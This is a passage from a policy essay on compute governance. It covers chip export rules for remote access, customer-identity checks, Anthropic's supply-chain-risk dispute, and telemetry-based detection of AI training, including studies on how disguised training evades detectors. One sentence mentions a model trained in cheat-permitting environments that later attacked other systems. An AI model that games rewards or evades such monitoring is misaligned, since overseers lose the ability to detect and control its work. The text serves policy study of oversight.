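If the report is right, Nvidia could influence which developers get compute without owning the data centres. A neocloud that needs Nvidia's guarantee to get a loan can't easily refuse its conditions. But the reported preference for smaller customers seems to be more about business than safety, since it would stop any one developer from gaining too much bargaining power. Nothing in the report suggests that Nvidia considered how safely those developers worked.

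Nvidia later set a limit more closely tied to the law. In November 2026 it said it would not sell to companies that rent more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report relayed by ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. It had been warning customers for months about a bill that would extend export controls to rented compute. The US government already uses a similar threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department considers a licence necessary when a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its compute.

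### Customer checks in American law

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of all foreign customers. The proposal relied on emergency economic powers and two executive orders, one from 2021 on malicious cyber activity and one from 2023 on AI. Providers would also have had to ensure that foreign resellers ran similar checks, and to report certain foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, according to Crowell's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024). They would have had to keep identity records for at least two years after an account closed.

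The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American businesses, objected that good cybersecurity practices would prevent abuse better than identity checks. The department had already proposed a similar alternative, under which providers with an approved programme to deter abuse could be exempt from the checks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI, which removed part of the rule's basis. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal that March, and no final version appears to have followed.

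American policy then moved towards export controls. In May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration had issued that January. BIS also published guidance for companies that sell chips to foreign clouds. A seller might need a licence if it knew the cloud would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance listed warning signs, such as a data centre operator that couldn't show it had enough power for the chips it ordered. The rules still didn't cover most ordinary commercial rental by Chinese companies.

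In July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the law as generally allowing data centres abroad to rent advanced chips to companies that couldn't buy them. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on the 19th, and the bureau will accept comments until January 2027.

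Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know it provides more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's 8-bit speed is about 1,979 trillion operations per second:

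1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip
12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that TechCrunch gave a similar figure of about 750. The limit is low, since 758 H100s need less than a megawatt and, at 40% utilisation, would take more than two years to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training. But the rule limits how many chips are available at once, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold limits total computation, so a Chinese company could stay under the new limit for years and eventually pass their threshold.

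The rule accounts for some splitting by adding up the compute that all the affected companies receive at one data centre, or across "linked" data centres that share work as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises data-centre owners to consider whether their sites could count as linked. A Chinese company could perhaps still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites, which would suit separate experiments but make one large training run awkward.

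Data-centre owners have duties even if they never imported the chips. If they start renting above the limit to an affected company, they need a licence for that change of use. Owners that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Systems used only for commercial recommendations, such as suggesting products in an online shop, are exempt if the exporter reports them.

The rule also forces chip sellers to learn about their customers' customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says sellers should keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly control its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the seller has to resolve the problem before shipping. WilmerHale says the checks may also have to cover permitted customers that train models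 for a Chinese company. Nvidia therefore has a legal reason to ask whom a neocloud serves, which it didn't clearly have when it reportedly demanded approval rights in August.

It isn't clear that the bureau has the power to do all this. It previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider doesn't send the user any hardware, software or technology. Cloud companies have relied on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Remote Access Security Act would explicitly extend the bureau's authority to rented compute. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not done so by mid-November. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

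BIS nevertheless claims that some of this rental was already illegal. It now interprets a 2023 rule against exporting chips "for an entity" headquartered in China as covering some chips that stay in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable". A court may have to decide. Until then, careful providers will probably refuse doubtful Chinese customers, since the penalty for being wrong could far exceed the lost rent.

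None of these rules requires an American cloud company to check whether an American developer is training a dangerous model. Providers have other duties, such as reporting child sexual abuse material they discover, but federal law mostly restricts access to compute based on where the customer is from.

### Duties in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on companies that supply or use AI systems and models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce those risks. A company that only rents out the machines does not have to identify the developer or measure its compute under the Act. Other EU laws require cloud companies to secure their systems and report serious security incidents.

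The EU's Digital Services Act limits how a hosting company can treat its customers. The company must explain its restrictions in its terms, apply them with due regard to fundamental rights, and give reasons when it suspends an account over illegal or prohibited content. Ordinary hosting companies don't have to offer a formal internal appeal, which the Act requires only of online platforms such as social networks. The Act is about content that customers store, so it is unclear how far it would help a developer whose provider objected to a training run.

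China has gone much further in requiring identity checks. Its Cybersecurity Law requires real-name registration for network access and several other online services, and network operators must keep logs for at least six months. Chinese cloud companies routinely verify their customers. Separate rules require companies that offer generative AI to the public to control its output and, in many cases, to register their algorithms with the government. These laws make customers easier to trace, but they serve political censorship as well as safety, so critics of customer checks elsewhere can reasonably cite them as a warning.

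### The designation of Anthropic

A government can also press suppliers to stop working with a developer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use it for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government had previously used such powers mainly against foreign companies.

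Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have made Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the military, choose between their military contracts and Anthropic. Anthropic relied on these three companies for most of its compute. The formal designation in March was narrower. Anthropic said it applied only to the use of Claude in work on military contracts.

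The three cloud companies said they would keep offering Claude to customers for other work. Microsoft also filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. A federal judge in California blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Anthropic's supply of compute kept growing throughout the dispute.

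The suppliers had strong commercial reasons to resist, given their stakes in Anthropic and its sales. They could also resist legally, because the written order didn't ban them from renting chips to Anthropic. If a clear and lawful order had banned this, they would probably have obeyed, as Microsoft did when it cut off Nayara Energy after EU sanctions. Dozens of contracts with different providers would not have helped Anthropic much if most of those providers also wanted military business.

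### Who holds the provider to account

The Pentagon complained that Anthropic, as a private company, should not decide which lawful uses to allow. Critics of compute oversight make the same objection to cloud companies. No one elected these companies, their contracts let them act on suspicion, and a wrongly suspended customer may go out of business before it can prove its innocence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also use a safety rule to delay a rival developer, or learn about its plans from the information it had to provide.

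If providers screened every customer, they would often flag harmless ones. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, ten of them dangerous, and its check catches 90% of the dangerous customers but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag nine dangerous customers and about 100 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would be harmless. These figures are invented, but any screening for rare behaviour has this problem.

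Heim and colleagues reply that oversight should cover only the few companies able to build frontier models. A provider could review 50 such customers individually instead of relying on an automated score. These customers are also large companies, so privacy law matters less for them than for individuals, and they can afford lawyers. But the proposal does less to protect a small laboratory whose supplier can already drop it for almost any reason.

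Another safeguard is to limit what the provider decides. Heim and colleagues describe enforcement as taking predefined actions when a customer breaks a rule. If a government wrote the rules and a provider only applied them, voters and courts would have some control over the rules. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the government could abuse that power too, and the dispute with Anthropic makes such abuse easy to imagine. Requiring a court order before cutting off a large lawful customer would reduce the danger but slow enforcement.

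How quickly a provider needs to act depends on the threat. A cyberattack may be over within hours, so the provider has to suspend the account first and hear the customer's side afterwards. A large training run lasts weeks or months, and an unfinished model on the provider's own machines can do relatively little harm. The provider can therefore usually give notice, explain its reasons and wait for an independent reviewer while the run continues.

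Campaigners for online speech have long asked platforms to publish how many accounts they remove, tell users why, and offer an appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. Compute providers could adopt the same practices. They could also keep the staff who check customers separate from those who sell compute or build competing models, and have an outside auditor verify the separation. But offering a truly independent appeal would mean giving up some control over whom they serve, which companies are unlikely to do unless the law or a very large customer requires it.

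## Technical detection and control of workloads

A provider can enforce rules on how customers use its chips only if it can tell what the chips are doing. Cloud companies don't usually read their customers' code or data, and some of their services make this impossible. But the companies still learn a good deal from running the machines.

### What a provider can see

To bill a customer, a cloud company has to know which chips the customer rented, how many and for how long. It also measures data entering or leaving the data centre, because it often charges for that. Its engineers find faults using telemetry, which is routine measurement of a machine's activity, such as its power draw, its memory use, how busy each processor is and how much data it exchanges with other machines. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers, large and small, and found that they often collected these measurements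 already.

Providers can usually recognize a very large training run from these records. The run occupies tens of thousands of closely linked chips for weeks, keeps them busy at a fairly constant rate, and exchanges little data with the internet. A chatbot running on the same number of chips receives questions and sends answers all day, and its load rises and falls with the number of people using it.

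### Why training leaves a different pattern

Inference consists of forward passes, in which data goes through the model's layers to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter contributed to the model's error, and an optimiser update, which changes the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). A chip can use the extra energy by running for longer, so it doesn't necessarily draw three times as much power while training. The timing of its activity is often a better sign of training than the amount of power it draws.

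*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the optimiser update is the easiest stage to recognise on a single chip. The chip probably spends most of this stage moving numbers in and out of memory, so it calculates less and its power draw dips briefly.

Training on many chips also makes power use rise and fall in a slower cycle. The chips all calculate at once, then combine their results before starting the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about a second, in which power falls by around 30% while the chips communicate. Power use during inference is usually less regular, because servers keep adding new requests and removing finished ones.

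### How much compute a job used

A job's size is easier to estimate than its type. The provider can use the same formula as for a customer's total (chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation). Heim and colleagues give the example of 60,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 34% utilisation. If each chip's peak speed is 10^15 operations a second, the total is:

60,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.34 = 1.6 × 10^26 operations

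Heim and colleagues give a total of 10^26 operations, which implies a peak of only about 630 trillion a second. Peak speed depends on the kind of arithmetic, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Any rule based on total operations therefore has to specify which kind of arithmetic counts.

Utilisation matters just as much. With the same chips and a peak of 10^15, the total would be 0.9 × 10^26 at 20% utilisation and 2.3 × 10^26 at 50%. The revoked 2023 order on AI had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, so this customer could have been above or below that threshold. A provider can get a better estimate from counters on the chips that record how much work the chips do.

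The bill alone still gives an upper limit on the compute any single job could have used. At full utilisation, these chips could perform 4.7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If a customer's upper limit is below the threshold, the provider doesn't need to examine that customer's telemetry.

A rule can also apply to a cluster's speed instead of a job's total operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the 2023 order covered cloud clusters faster than 10^20 operations a second with links of more than 100 gigabits a second. At the peak speed assumed above, that would take 100,000 chips. The provider knows a cluster's speed before the customer starts work but learns a job's total only as the job runs.

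### Three studies from 2026

Researchers tested three ways of recognising training in 2026. Two of the studies used real chips, while the third was a simulation.

| | Rahman and Tajdari, June | Gargiulo and Kulp, September | Kimpson and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Real chips, in up to eight-GPU machines | One real chip in a laboratory | Simulated data centre |
| Signal | Nine built-in counters, read once a second | Current in the chip's power cables, sampled 10 million times a second | Power draw of the whole site, sampled 20 times a second |
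| Sample | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 930 five-second recordings | 200 five-minute traces of each class |
| Result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of undisguised training detected |
| Errors | 1.1% of training missed, 3.06% false alarms | About 3% of recordings misclassified | Up to 4% of training missed, with false alarms set at 1% |

Rahman and Tajdari had the most varied sample. They ran 867 training jobs, 352 inference jobs and 185 others, including scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it classified 30 seconds of readings at a time. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate.

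Rahman and Tajdari used counters that come with Nvidia's chips, which measure things like temperature, power and memory use and don't noticeably slow a job down. They report that another monitoring method, based on Nvidia's detailed profiling tool, adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time. But their experiments were tiny compared with frontier training. They used about 117 GPU-hours in total, which a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would get through in about four seconds.

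Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded its readings while the chip ran 17 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work, and they tested it on models that weren't in its training data. It had a macro-F1 score of 0.955. This metric counts both misses and false alarms, and weights the three classes equally.

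The high sampling rate may be unnecessary, since keeping only one measurement in 256 made little difference. A bigger concern is that every training recording included at least one complete optimiser update. A random five-second sample from a real job might not include one, so it could be harder to classify. The results also come from a single chip, and other chips may behave differently.

Kimpson and colleagues had no power measurements from a real multi-GPU data centre, so they generated artificial ones. They took most of their model of power use during training from published work based on real data centres and GPUs, but they designed the inference model themselves and didn't check it against real measurements. Their detector uses a method developed for sonar to follow the rhythm of training as it speeds up and slows down. In the simulation, it worked well if the meter took at least two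 readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second.

The simulated data centre was also simpler than most clouds. One job accounted for 90% of the peak AI power, and eight smaller ones shared the rest. If a hundred customers shared a meter, each one's pattern of power use would be much fainter. Site-level metering therefore seems better suited to a data centre that mostly serves one developer, such as Colossus 1, than to a general-purpose cloud.

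All three studies found that disguising training makes it harder to detect, but usually also makes it slower or less efficient. A detector's accuracy on ordinary customers could therefore be misleadingly high, because the customers a provider most wants to catch have a reason to hide. Heim and colleagues had other doubts about earlier research of this kind, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, whereas a provider has to deal with whatever software its customers bring.

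### When forbidden jobs are rare

As with customer screening, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose customers say that 10,000 jobs are inference, but ten are really training runs that the rules forbid. A detector catches 95% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

Forbidden jobs flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
Permitted jobs flagged: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8

The provider would flag about 209 jobs, of which only 4.5% would be forbidden. By contrast, about 97% of the detector's alarms were correct in Rahman and Tajdari's study, where 62% of the runs were training. If only ten jobs in 10,000 were training, about 3% of the alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

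The provider would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1% for half of the flagged jobs to be forbidden. It might do better by checking fewer jobs. If only 200 of the 10,000 jobs were large enough to matter, and those included all ten forbidden ones, the provider could check just those 200. It would then flag about 13 jobs, and more than two-thirds of them would be forbidden.

The provider could run a second test on the 209 flagged jobs. If this test was equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 13 jobs would remain, nine of them forbidden. But two tests based on power would probably make many of the same mistakes. Kimpson and colleagues' detector detects a steady rhythm, which some other workloads also have. A customer that runs millions of documents through a model in regular batches might trigger the detector every time.

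More frequent testing causes more false alarms. A detector that checks a data centre every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues reduced false alarms by combining evidence from many checks. Their combined test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days in which no large training run took place.

Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high if each alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator. They suggest asking customers what they plan to run, checking the answers automatically, and having staff investigate the unclear cases. Providers would then use the detector mainly to choose which customers to question further.

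### Why the pattern doesn't reveal purpose

Even a correct alarm shows only that a customer is training a model. Suppose two companies train the same model for a week on the same number of chips, one to find security flaws so that programmers can repair them and the other to exploit them. Their bills and power draw could be practically identical, because the chips do much the same arithmetic in both cases. In Anthropic's experiment with environments that let a model cheat, telemetry would probably have done little to show which version would later attack other systems.

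The same problem affects inference. Generating medical advice takes about as much compute as generating fraudulent letters of the same length. A provider that wants to know a workload's purpose needs other evidence, such as the customer's own description, complaints from victims or a test of the finished model.

The amount of compute a job uses helps indicate its risk, because it limits how capable a new model is likely to be. But a customer can adapt a capable open-weight model with little compute, so a small job isn't necessarily harmless.

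### Confidential computing

Companies have long encrypted data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, so whoever controls the machine might be able to read it. Confidential computing prevents this by running the job in an isolated part of the hardware that the machine's owner can't inspect.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer confidential computing. Amazon's staff can maintain the machines used for it only through a small set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. This is especially attractive to a developer whose cloud company also builds competing models.

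With confidential computing, the provider still knows how many chips the customer rented, how long they ran, how much power they drew and how much data went in and out. From this it could estimate the size of a job and might recognise training, but it couldn't see which model the customer was training or on what data.

The same hardware could also help a developer prove something about its work without revealing the details. Suppose a regulator requires a test for dangerous abilities before a developer sells access to a model:

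1. The developer and the regulator agree on a test program. They record its hash, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the program.
2. The developer loads the program and its secret model into the protected hardware.
3. The hardware runs the test. It then signs the result, along with the hashes of the program and the model, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
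4. The regulator checks the signature and the program's hash. It learns that the agreed program tested a particular model, but it never receives the model.

The developer would still have to show that the model it sells has the same hash as the one it tested. The regulator would also have to trust the manufacturer, and the proof would be only as useful as the test. Proving how a developer trained a model is harder than proving that it ran one test. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that proofs about a customer's code and data needed more technical development. In April 2026, Ansari still counted cryptographic proof of training among the least mature methods.

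If such proofs become practical, a cloud company could require one before renting out chips. It could then enforce more detailed conditions than telemetry allows while seeing less of its customers' data.

### Controls built into chips

Some proposals would put the controls in the chip itself. A location check, for example, would help a government find out whether someone had smuggled a chip abroad. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using servers in several places can narrow the area down, but the check doesn't show who is renting the chip or why.

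A usage licence would let a chip perform only a set amount of computation. In one design that Ansari describes, tiny circuits count down an allowance and switch off essential functions when it runs out. The owner then needs a new licence with a valid digital signature. Each licence is tied to a random number from the chip, so nobody can use it twice. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use less than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

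Another design would send all data entering or leaving the AI chip through a separate processor in a tamper-proof case. That processor would be easier to protect than thousands of circuits spread across a chip, but if it failed, the whole control system would fail. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this design would slow the chip down.

The cheapest option is to adapt counters that chips already have. An H100 can record its operations, memory use and power draw, but Nvidia designed those counters to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering, so they are better suited to monitoring chips whose owners cooperate.

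Ansari rates 20 hardware controls on a scale from deployable now to speculative. Controls rated "near-term" need engineering but no fundamental research, and those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype.

| Control | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Billing and machine records | Deployable now |
| Telling training from other work | Deployable now if customers cooperate, near-term if they try to hide |
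| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI when combined with other signals |
| Location checks | Feasibility research under way, according to Rahman and Tajdari |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Usage licences and other limits enforced by the chip | Among the least mature |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these controls, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips already in use would lack the controls, but if the world's compute continued to triple annually, those chips would make up about 1% of it after four years. They could still be dangerous if misused, because better methods let developers do more with the same hardware.

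Controls in chips would also make telemetry more trustworthy. A cloud company can usually rely on readings from its own machines, but a regulator checking that company can't, because the company controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari want chips to protect the counters from tampering and sign the readings, and they want a way to confirm that nobody has altered the monitoring software. Ansari thinks the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable if inspectors can detect tampering, as inspectors of nuclear material try to do.

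Usage licences might give Nvidia or a government control that cloud companies now have, because whoever issues the licences could stop a developer's chips in any data centre. The developer couldn't avoid this by changing cloud companies if they all used the same chips. But a mistake or a stolen signing key could also shut down harmless work, and foreign buyers might avoid chips that another country's government could disable.

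### Privacy and the case for coarse records

A government can demand more from a provider that can find out more about its customers. Lu considers how far the US Constitution limits such demands. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, but doesn't restrict a company that monitors customers for its own reasons. But if a law made a provider search encrypted data that it would never otherwise examine, courts might treat the provider as an agent of the government.

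Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy, much like someone who locks a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees. He compares encryption to writing in a code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment hasn't historically protected. Courts haven't settled how the amendment applies to encrypted data in the cloud.

Lu also thinks that forcing providers to write decryption software would probably violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, and the software would contradict the providers' promises of privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI unlocked it another way before the courts resolved the question. Critics say that code that only performs a function isn't protected speech.

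The reply to these objections is that a government may not need to see the data. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect the phone numbers a person dials, because the caller gives them to the phone company. Lu thinks the same reasoning probably applies to records of how much compute a customer bought and used. A law could probably also require providers to report when a training run took place and how much compute it used, since they can record both without reading anyone's data.

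Making a provider judge whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks would be harder to justify, because that judgement is partly a matter of opinion and might require inspecting private data. In its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department didn't explain how to identify such models.

Lu admits that compute oversight may become less useful as regulators receive less information. Coarse records would probably be enough to enforce a rule requiring developers to declare very large training runs, but they wouldn't be enough to enforce one about what a model learns or how safely it behaves.

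Physical measurements can also reveal more than a customer expects. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered a model's design, its weights and even users' text from hardware signals. A law that allows power monitoring should therefore limit how detailed the readings are and how long anyone can keep them. Detecting a large training run might not require much detail, since two readings a second were enough in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation.
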